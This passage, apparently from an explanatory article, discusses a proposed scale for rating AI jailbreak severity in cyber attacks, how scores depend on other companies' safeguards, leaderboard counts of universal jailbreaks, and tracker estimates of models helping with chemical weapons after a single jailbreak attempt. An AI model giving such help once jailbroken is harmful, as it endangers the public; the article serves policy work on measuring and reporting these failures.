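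If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would also have scored 0 for capability gain. A common scale might then have helped the company and the government agree on a smaller response. But they would still have needed to agree on the tests, which take time and expertise.

Comparing a jailbreak with what is already available also makes its score depend on other companies' safeguards. In July, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If attackers can easily jailbreak one capable model, a jailbreak of another adds less to their abilities and deserves a lower score. A company with weak safeguards could therefore lower the scores for jailbreaks of its competitors' models. Each score would be accurate even though the overall danger had increased.

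The framework covers only cyber attacks, although misuse of biology and chemistry is also a concern. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates how often a model helps with chemical weapons in response to a single jailbreak attempt. Its estimates are 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

The Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. A rating scale also depends on researchers reporting what they find, and AI Frontiers argues that they have no safe and reliable way to do so. Anthropic has opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may need a shared reporting system.
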